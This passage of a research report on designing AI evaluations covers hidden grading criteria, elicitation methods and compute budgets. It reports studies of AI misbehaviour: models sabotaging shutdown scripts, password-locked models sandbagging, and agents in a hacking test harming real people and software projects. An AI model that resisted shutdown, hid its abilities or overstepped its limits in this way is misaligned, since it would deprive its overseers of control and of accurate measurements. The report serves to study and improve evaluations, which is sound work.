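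Part of the rise came from the harness. In July, OpenAI looked into why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play simple puzzle games. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

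OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize largely accepted the argument. The Decoder quotes Chollet as saying that such settings are fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now tests models with both a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. The provider adapter uses each developer's own memory features. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

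The launch prompt told models that their reply would carry over, but not that their private reasoning would disappear. A model that knew this could have copied its conclusions into the reply. Whether a model should have to discover this for itself depends on what the score is used to show. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to win with the minimal interface, and for that purpose deciding what to write down is part of the test. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score is not evidence that the model was bad at discovering goals, because the same model did much better once it could remember what it had discovered.

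More elaborate harnesses have produced even larger gains. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write its theory of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to search for a plan before acting. Across four model configurations, scores on the public games ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% with the basic harness and from 86.1% to 99.2% with the new one. They conclude that leading models did not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.

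Not all of this machinery is necessary. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort with a text description of the game and ordinary coding tools, completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Both results come from publicly downloadable games, and Rodionov notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the games, so they may have been in its training data. A harness can also help only on the games its designers had in mind. One built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another.

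The most direct check on goal discovery would be to tell a model the rules and see whether it then wins. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, did this informally on a difficult level of LS20. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its action budget with only screenshots, but won in six actions when it also had a briefing on what each object did. This is one model on one level, and the briefing explained the mechanics as well as the goal. The same model completed the game's opening level in 12 to 24 actions when it received the board as a picture, but failed after more than 200 when it received the board as a grid of numbers. That was also a single trial, but it suggests that some failures to find the goal were failures to perceive the board.

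At launch, the foundation contrasted its 100% figure for people with scores below 1% for models, but only the models' scores measure efficiency. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% for efficiency on the public games, because many people did not finish and many who did took more actions than the median. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% in July was already fairly close to that average.

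### Admitting ignorance

A knowledge test can leave the penalty for a wrong answer unstated, even though it has no goal for the model to discover. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks lead models to bluff. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Nearly all of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

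The obvious remedy is to subtract marks for wrong answers, as some human examinations do. Kalai and his colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty. They propose giving the model a confidence target t and telling it to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

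p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. With 75% it costs three, and with 90% it costs nine.

Consider a model that is 60% sure of an answer. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and the model should answer. At 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering yields an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and the model should decline. The model's knowledge and confidence are the same in both cases. If the evaluator doesn't state the penalty, no policy is right for both, and the score partly reflects whether the model's tendency to answer or decline suits the penalty the evaluator chose.

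Stating the target also lets the evaluator check whether a model can judge which of its answers are likely to be right. As the target rises from 50% to 90%, a model with good judgement should decline more questions and be right more often on those it still answers. A model that answers everything at every target either can't tell when it is likely to be wrong or is ignoring the instruction. With a single hidden penalty, the evaluator could not distinguish either fault from a reasonable guess that wrong answers aren't penalised.

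*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, falls between the two approaches. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. The prompt tells the model to make it clear if it doesn't know the answer, because that is better than getting it wrong.

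The prompt therefore indicates the direction of the penalty but not its size. If a correct answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The prompt does not state that threshold, and a cautious reader could think the model should answer only when nearly certain. Two models with the same knowledge could use thresholds of 40% and 90% and both follow the instruction.

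Recent models differ widely in how readily they guess. To compute its "hallucination rate", Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share on which the model guessed instead of abstaining. In late October 2026, it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*).

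Since the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than making an error, its wording does little to explain why a model would guess on more than half of the questions it can't answer. These rates are good evidence of how models respond to a general request for caution, which is about as much guidance as a careful user would give, but weaker evidence of whether a model can recognise its own ignorance. GPT-6.2 Astra might abstain far more often if the prompt specified a nine-point penalty for wrong answers.

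A model with a lower hallucination rate can also know less. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first has a hallucination rate of 50%, with 10 wrong answers, and the second has a rate of 4%, with two. On the index, the first scores 70 and the second 48. A hospital might still prefer the second if it considers one wrong answer worse than several missing ones. The reason to state the penalty for wrong answers is that it reflects somebody's judgement about the harm an error does, and the model cannot infer whose.

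### Shutdown resistance

When evaluators test whether an agent tends to behave unsafely, such as by disabling its own off switch, they can't ask it for that behaviour. But if they tell the agent too little, they can mistake an ordinary misunderstanding for defiance.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, run by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers gave a model a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer it controlled. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could find and edit the script that the shutdown depended on.

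In an early version, the instructions told the model that it might get a shutdown message and asked it to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. When the researchers removed that request, the number rose to 79. The first result is more troubling because the model was acting against an instruction. In the second version, its only assignment was to finish the problems, and the script was about to prevent that. Many programmers would fix a script that kept interrupting their work.

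Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that even the first version was ambiguous. It told the model to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which took priority if it couldn't do both. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read the models' reasoning and found that it described the shutdown as an obstacle to the task and did not express a wish to survive. When they rewrote the instruction so that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, o3 and the smaller o4-mini complied in every run.

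This paired design, like those used to measure missing requirements, changes what we can conclude from the first result. If o3 had wanted to keep running badly enough to disobey a request, a clearer request should not have eliminated the sabotage. A mistaken view of the priorities explains both results more simply. In terms of the earlier formula, the clarification showed that the problem lay mostly in q, knowing what the user wanted, rather than w, the willingness to do it.

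Palisade replied with much larger experiments, covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. They confirmed that the strength and clarity of the instruction made a great difference. But some models interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in one configuration 97% of the time. Models were also more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than in the user's message, although models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight. Palisade concluded that ambiguity could not fully explain the resistance.

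It also found more resistance when the message said that the model would never run again. A drive for self-preservation would produce this result, but stating the consequence also gives the model a cue. A model trained on many stories about machines that refuse to die may take the sentence as a sign that it is in such a story, much as Orne's subjects inferred from the panic button what kind of experiment they had joined.

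Whether the unclarified test is fair depends on the claim it is used to support. Nobody writes perfect instructions, and an operator in an emergency may have no time to say which instruction takes priority. A safe agent should arguably treat a shutdown as overriding its task without being told. On that view, the 79 sabotaged runs are a serious finding about o3's default behavior, and the DeepMind result is a finding about how to prevent such sabotage. Neither result supports the claim that o3 wanted to survive.

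The clarified test is also limited, because a model that values its survival might still obey a firm instruction if it expected punishment or recognised the situation as a test. Perfect compliance therefore shows only that the instruction works under those conditions, and leaves open the original question of what the model would do without it.

### Lessons from ape language research

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think much research of this kind is overstated. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare studies of AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had lived with the apes reported that the animals signed remarkable sentences. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated or responded to what the trainers had just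 signed.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. They argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe behaviour without a control condition or a clear hypothesis, have no agreed theory of what scheming is, and use words such as "wants" and "deceives" before an experiment has shown that they apply. Some scenarios also push the model towards the behaviour, for instance by telling it to achieve a goal at all costs and then leaving evidence that its developers mean to stop it. They argue that the evidence does not yet support the conclusions people draw from it, but not that scheming is impossible or not worth studying.

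Their criticism applies well to the early shutdown experiment. The researchers observed a striking behaviour and compared two prompts, but they had no condition that separated a wish to survive from a wish to finish the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added one by changing a few words. The later Palisade study tested many models and varied the prompt systematically, which is closer to what Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

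A defender of the early demonstrations could reasonably argue that one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Developers would want to know that a model has rewritten its shutdown script even if nobody understands why, just as an airline would want to know that an engine had stopped in flight. Demanding a full theory first could delay the warning. Harm also matters when an agent causes it by misreading its priorities.

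That answer defends only the claim that models sometimes disable a shutdown script, not claims about how often they would do so in real use or about their motives. The remedy also depends on the cause. If the model misunderstood, developers can write clearer instructions and train it to give shutdown requests priority. If it understood and resisted, clearer instructions may just teach it to recognize when resistance is likely to fail.

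### Withhold only what the construct requires

All three cases suggest that an evaluator should withhold only what the agent must supply for the score to measure the construct, and state everything else.

| Claim | The agent must supply | The evaluator should state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can discover goals in an unfamiliar game | The rules and the goal | That actions count, and what it will remember between turns |
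| The model knows when it doesn't know | Its confidence in each answer | What a wrong answer costs |
| The agent resists shutdown knowingly | The decision to resist | That shutdown takes priority over the task |

Under this rule, whether to state the goal depends on the claim being tested, even when the task is the same. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model bluffs in ordinary conversation should not state a penalty for wrong answers, because users don't, and should report how often the model guessed rather than deduct points under a scale it never saw. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent gives shutdown priority by default has to leave that priority out of the instructions, and should describe the result as a default rather than a motive.

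An evaluator could evade the rule by broadening the construct to include guessing whatever the instructions omit. For instance, an evaluator could claim that a truly intelligent player would guess that the number of actions affects the score. But then the games would measure how well a player guesses the scoring as well as how well it learns, and the foundation would have to show that people who learn quickly also make that guess. Some human testers tried to save actions while others rushed through the games, which suggests that quick learners may not. Evaluators can make this evasion harder by defining the construct before they see any scores.

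In a safety test, a sentence about shutdown priority also draws the model's attention to shutdown, and a model that notices this may behave better than it otherwise would. The evaluator can reduce this effect by placing the sentence among a dozen routine rules about file names, spending limits and working hours, and by using the same rules in runs without a shutdown.

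## How much capability do evaluations miss without deliberate elicitation?

Telling an agent the grading criteria is only one part of elicitation. An agent that knows exactly what the grader checks can still perform well below its best, because it may lack a tool, run out of time, or submit the first answer that looks right.

### The parts of elicitation

If the agent preparing sales figures for the board leaves out the regional breakdown, the simplest remedy is to ask for it in the instructions. Showing the agent last quarter's report might work even better, because an example also conveys the layout, the level of detail, and requirements the evaluator forgot to write down.

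If the agent knows what to do but can't open the spreadsheet, better tools or a better harness may reveal that it can handle the analysis. A larger compute budget shows whether it would have finished with more time. Evaluators usually set this budget in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Repeated attempts distinguish an agent that never gets the breakdown right from one that does so one time in five. Fine-tuning, or training the model further, often on a few examples, can bring out an ability that no known prompt reveals. It can also teach a new ability, so a higher score after long training is weaker evidence of what the model could do before.

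Instructions about how to work may add little. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a classification of the software around coding agents, describes an experiment where prompts that added or removed testing changed the results by at most 2.6 percentage points. By contrast, models in TiGanEval met far more of the requirements when told to look for them than when told not to, and the repairs that raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench included a new harness. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but a capable agent probably has its own testing habits, while it has no substitute for missing information or tools.

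### Which failures to fix

In 2024 METR published example elicitation guidelines for measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. That work matters because people who steal a model can fine-tune it, and the many users of a public model will try clever prompts. The evaluator practises elicitation on one set of tasks, then runs the model on another set and sorts the remaining failures into three types.

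Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and the same fix works on nearly every task. Examples are refusing on ethical grounds, waiting for a confirmation that will never come, and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget unused. The evaluator should fix these and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix, and they count against the model if they persist after the practice stage. METR calls a third type trade-offs. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to be less careful would cause mistakes elsewhere.

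The guidelines call a failure caused by a hidden criterion spurious if the instructions are ambiguous and the agent interprets them reasonably. By that rule, an agent that stopped at the stated target in METR's own faulty tasks should have passed. A second rule, which is harder to apply, treats missing information as a spurious problem if adding the same text to every prompt would supply it, but as a real limitation if the agent needs a different hint for each task. The unstated file path in Terminal-Bench belongs to a single task, so this rule would count it against the model. The ambiguity rule gives the better answer, because no amount of skill would produce the path.

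METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. It deliberately made the recommendations lean towards higher scores. If rerunning or excluding tasks lowers the total score, METR regards that as a sign that someone is gaming the evaluation.

Some developers now make similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to use fine-tuning, optimised prompts, teams of agents and whichever tools raise performance most, and to match the resources of likely attackers. The review gave this commitment 75%, partly because the developer does not say what resources it thinks attackers have or how much compute it spends on fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the effort was enough.

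### Abilities hidden on purpose

An evaluator who raises a model's score from 40% to 60% does not know whether the model could have reached 90%. To test elicitation methods, researchers need a model whose real ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not. In the programming experiments, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

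On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well below its real ability, however many it was trained on. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, since evaluators may have nobody who can demonstrate the task well.

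Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability at writing and criticising code, but did much worse on competition mathematics. The imitated model was so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Similarly, reinforcement learning should fail to teach an agent an unstated requirement that it never satisfies by chance, because there are no successes to reward.

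Those experiments did not test whether better prompts could unlock the models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on some tests. The other team had 160 working hours to identify those two without training the models, using methods that included worked examples and sixteen system prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly.

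Prompting failed most clearly on a model called Cedar, which imitated a smaller Llama model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar made a plausible counting error and answered 8. With the password, it gave the correct answer, 11. Prompting raised Cedar's scores less than it raised the scores of two honest models. Even apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes helped honest models, and different models responded to different prompts. Prompting worked better on the second model that was hiding its ability, raising its score on a hacking test by 8 points.

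Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the test restored both models to full performance, while training them not to refuse requests had no effect. Demonstrations from a different test worked only if the model was hiding its ability broadly. Otherwise, the demonstration had to come from the test where the ability was missing, and an evaluator may not know in advance which test that is.

The single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. These increases were false alarms for the team trying to catch models that hide their capabilities, but they may also mean that the honest models' original scores were too low. A demonstration shows what a good answer looks like, so it can reveal an unstated requirement as well as unlock a hidden capability, and a higher score doesn't show which happened.

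Evaluators who can't train a model have fewer options. One is prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that this partly recovered the hidden ability without training or demonstrations. One of its two test models had been given extra training to make the lock harder to break, which changed the model's internal activity when the password was absent.

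All these results may be too optimistic. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform to serve their own goals. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The experiments also leave out the problem of hidden criteria almost entirely, because a password-locked model receives a clear question that it can answer but answers it badly. This is closest to a low w in the earlier formula. The experiments therefore show how to get a model to use an ability, but not how to help one that has misunderstood the task.

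### Extra demands on smaller models

Even an honest model may fail a test because of difficulties unrelated to the ability being measured, which developmental psychologists call task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones.

The researchers measured each ability in two ways. To test grammar, for example, they asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, and separately checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. The second method doesn't require the model to understand a question about grammar. For reasoning problems, they compared writing out an answer with choosing between given ones. One problem says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the easier version, the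 model only had to assign the correct price for the coat, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting wrong one.

Models generally did worse on the more demanding version, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. But the pattern depends on how researchers construct the easier version. Hu and Frank cite a study that found models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, and they think this may be because the study's wrong options were designed to be tempting.

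These experiments tested open models from 2024 and earlier on short questions. In recent tests of agents, one restriction had the opposite effect, hiding more of the stronger models' ability than of the weaker models'.

### Larger compute budgets

That restriction is a small token budget. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual and let them submit an answer repeatedly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report these average gains, in percentage points:

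| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, told if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
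| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains from tokens and from resubmission come from the same runs, so they overlap and can't be added. The gains from larger budgets varied greatly between models. HealthBench awards partial credit, so its budget column uses the benchmark's own points. Its last two columns show the rise in the share of runs above a fixed score.

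A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even when the model did not know which one. This rule suits a task where the user can easily check the result, such as breaking into a computer, but it is too generous for a medical question, where the patient would receive one answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores, particularly on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

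Extra tokens improved scores on SWE-Bench Pro only slightly, partly because its usual budget is already large. But one would also expect a small gain on a benchmark with many hidden criteria, because an agent can't learn from extra time that a test requires two spaces instead of one. An evaluator who saw the score level off might conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability. Telling the model whether each submission was correct did help, perhaps because it could then try other interpretations, although such feedback would help any search for an answer.

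The effect of a larger budget is clearest in hacking. AISI tests models on capture-the-flag tasks like those in Cybench and estimates each model's time horizon at 80% success, instead of METR's 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases this estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are better at using the extra tokens.

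Many of these tests are affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and a run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each run several times. The success rate rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

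AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5 million limit for tracking progress over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI acknowledges that the limit and a simple harness understate what models can do. But without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. For other purposes, AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find out how large a budget must be before the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing.

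More compute does not always help. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra's average score was 1.0 point lower with more reasoning effort, which could easily be chance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra budget raised scores on the Cybench hacking puzzles but made no meaningful difference in a run on defensive security tasks. AISI thinks compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. An agent can't check its work against a criterion it doesn't know about.

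Some of the measured gains may be overestimates. *Beyond Success Rate* estimates performance at a small budget by cutting off a run that had a larger one, and McFadyen and colleagues' curves also come from long runs. An agent that knew it had to stop early might have taken fewer risks or submitted sooner. The cut-off is then a kind of hidden criterion, like the number of actions in ARC-AGI-3.

### What agents are told in safety evaluations

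If the instructions state the goal, hidden criteria should have little effect on the score, and budgets and tools should matter more. Published descriptions of safety evaluations mostly support this, but they also show that instructions can be wrong even when the goal is clear.

The best evidence is on hacking. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI says it explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. With up to 100 million tokens, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million. A smaller token budget could therefore have turned occasional success into total failure, even though the model was told what to do.

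The agent doesn't have to guess the designer's preferred method either, at least in the newest of these networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected network with no planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run. A grader that required a particular route would have missed this ability.

The omissions in these tests tend to raise scores. A real attacker has to avoid detection, but The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could break into the network noisily and still get full marks. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

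A mistake in July 2026 showed that instructions can be flawed even when the goal is clear. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with open internet access. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI had not told the agents to avoid this, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed the instruction. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge could not be solved within the intended limits. That could lower the score of an agent that respected the limits and gave up, and favour one that ignored them. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works.

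METR's time-horizon tasks are also supposed to state their goals clearly, although the errors described earlier show that some did not. A January 2026 METR article by one of the original study's main authors lists clear goals among the ways the tasks differ from real work, which is often poorly defined and depends on project-specific knowledge. The suite also has no tasks that involve conversation with a person. Once METR has fixed the faulty tasks, hidden criteria should therefore lower its estimates very little. The estimates may instead overstate how well agents handle vague requests.

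A few remaining faults would still greatly affect claims about reliability. The same author points out that if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's time horizon at 99% reliability to be zero. The same faults would barely change the estimates at 50% reliability. The effect of a hidden criterion on a safety decision therefore depends partly on the success rate the decision requires.

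Open-ended research leaves more for the agent to guess, as METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 and the research tasks in TiGanEval showed. Scores on such tasks will understate how much a model could speed up the work of researchers who already know what they want to measure.

For biology, the published evidence is much weaker, partly because test questions about dangerous experiments can themselves be hazardous. Hidden criteria can affect scores much more when a test asks for a laboratory plan and marks it against an expert's checklist than when it uses multiple-choice questions, because a model may leave out a safety step or a common cause of failure that it could have supplied if asked.

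HealthBench's graders use checklists of this kind, written by doctors for each conversation, although it is not a test of dangerous biology. Extra tokens hardly changed the scores, while repeated submissions raised them even without feedback. Resubmitting may have raised scores because each new answer happened to include different points from the checklist, or because the grader's marks varied from one answer to the next. Giving some models the checklist in advance would help separate these explanations, and would show how much of the original shortfall came from not knowing what to include.

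### Does stating the criteria give too much help?

A critic could object that an evaluator who explains the scoring tests the agent under ideal conditions, since real users seldom write such complete instructions. This objection is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but including a French dictionary is not. By this standard, an evaluator may tell the agent that the board wants figures by region, but not which columns to add up.

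Some criteria, such as the online shop's need to charge each order exactly once, give away part of the solution. A less experienced engineer might never have thought of that requirement, so the higher score from stating it shows what the agent can do for someone who already understands the problem.

Whether that is the right score depends on who might misuse the model. A skilled attacker who wants to steal a company's files knows what success looks like and can rewrite the instructions after each failure. Telling the agent the goal therefore gives it no more help than this attacker would. The same is true of telling the agent whether an attack worked, because the attacker would find out immediately.

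A novice who wants to grow a dangerous virus may not know which steps usually fail, so they can't ask the model to focus on them. If the evaluator includes those steps in the prompt, the test supplies expertise the novice lacks and may overstate how much the model would help. Leaving them out tests whether the model would volunteer the crucial advice. But a low score would be poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and if the model does have it, a novice could still get it by asking what usually goes wrong.

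## How can an evaluator tell inability from not having been told?

An evaluator can run the same tasks with and without the criterion in the instructions, and compare the results to work out why an agent failed. Some checks that take less work should come first, because an agent will fail a broken task with or without the criterion, which looks like inability.

### Checks before running the agent

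The evaluator starts by listing everything the grader checks, down to file names, formats and numerical tolerances, and marks where the agent could learn each item. For the agent preparing sales figures for the board, the list might look like this:

| What the grader checks | Where the agent could learn it |
|---|---|
| The quarterly totals are right | The instructions |
| The figures are broken down by region | Emails about closing an office |
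| The original spreadsheet is unchanged | Ordinary good practice |
| The new file is called board_final.xlsx | Nowhere |

The evaluator adds the file name to the instructions because there is no reason to withhold it. The evaluator leaves out the regional breakdown only if the evaluation is meant to test whether the agent can infer what the manager wants. The list should also include rules that the evaluator cares about but the grader doesn't check, such as a ban on looking up the answer.

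Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that unstated assumptions about answer format led to underestimating performance by 5.3%. They recommend specifying the format in the task, and if the agent then ignores the format, they count that as a true failure.

Next, an expert who has seen only the instructions and the agent's files attempts the task. The person who wrote the task can't do this, because they already know what the tests look for. If the expert also leaves out the regional breakdown, the agent's omission is weak evidence that it is bad at inferring goals. One expert may be careless or lucky, so it is better to use two or three and record which items each one missed.

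Anthropic recommends creating a reference solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable and the grader works. But this doesn't reveal hidden criteria. In the Pylint task, for example, the original fix passes because the tests use the function name from that fix. The evaluator should also grade a correct solution written by someone who has not seen the tests, such as the expert.

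An agent that does nothing should fail, but Zhu and colleagues found that one that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customer requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader marked an empty response to them as correct. In the earlier formula, such tasks have a high b, the chance of passing without aiming at the criterion.

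### Running each task both ways

The evaluator then runs every task both with and without the criterion stated, as in the full-specification experiments. The model, harness, budget and grader stay the same. The sentence that states the criterion should give the goal but not the method.

Each run needs a fresh environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the project history left by previous attempts. In a paired design, files left from a run where the agent was told the criterion could reveal it to an agent that isn't meant to know it.

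A longer instruction might help just by making the agent more careful. To check this, the evaluator can add a third set of runs that replace the criterion with a sentence of similar length about something the grader ignores, such as using the same currency symbol throughout. If that sentence raises the score as much as the criterion does, not knowing the criterion probably wasn't why the agent failed.

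An evaluator can check whether the model recognises the criterion by questioning separate copies of it, a method similar to Orne's quasi-controls. Each copy reads the instructions and files but does not do the task, and answers an open question such as "What would the person who asked for this want to see in the finished work?" Because the question may itself be a cue, the evaluator doesn't score these copies on the task, and their answers may overstate how often the model thinks of the criterion unprompted. If 18 of 20 copies mention regions but the scored runs rarely include them, the agent probably has some other difficulty. If no copy mentions regions, the agent probably didn't know they were wanted.

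Transcripts of the failed runs show whether the agent mentioned the criterion, whether it tried to meet it, and where the attempt went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also recording what the grader saw and how it decided, because the grader may be at fault. They cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of METR's software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that some models refuse a task outright while others stop engaging without explanation, and that graders count both as failures.

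An evaluation may produce too many transcripts for people to read. NIST uses AI reviewers to flag suspected cheating, and found them more reliable when it gave them each task's intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Evaluators could use the same method to look for hidden criteria by giving the reviewers a list of everything the grader checks.

An evaluator who compares the agent with people should give both the same instructions, because experts who have seen the grading rubric would outperform an equally able agent that has not. Testing people with and without the criterion requires separate groups, since someone who has read it can't forget it for a second attempt.

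### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs three agents on 100 tasks, once in each condition. These figures are invented:

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both ways | 34 | 30 | 20 |
| Passed only with the criterion stated | 36 | 12 | 5 |
| Passed only with the criterion unstated | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Failed both ways | 24 | 48 | 55 |
| Score, criterion unstated | 40% | 40% | 40% |
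| Score, criterion stated | 70% | 42% | 25% |
| Gap, with 95% margin of error | +30 ± 11 | +2 ± 9 | −15 ± 9 |

An evaluator who ran only the unstated version would see three identical agents.

Only the tasks on which the two runs disagree contribute to the gap. If an agent gains g tasks when the instructions state the criterion and loses l, out of n tasks in all, the gap is (g − l)/n and its standard error is

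√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

For agent X this is √(36 + 6 − 9)/100, or 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so the margin is too narrow if, for example, many fail because the same machine runs out of memory. Larger studies can use a generalised linear mixed model, which can allow for differences in difficulty between tasks. NIST showed, using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, that this kind of model often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

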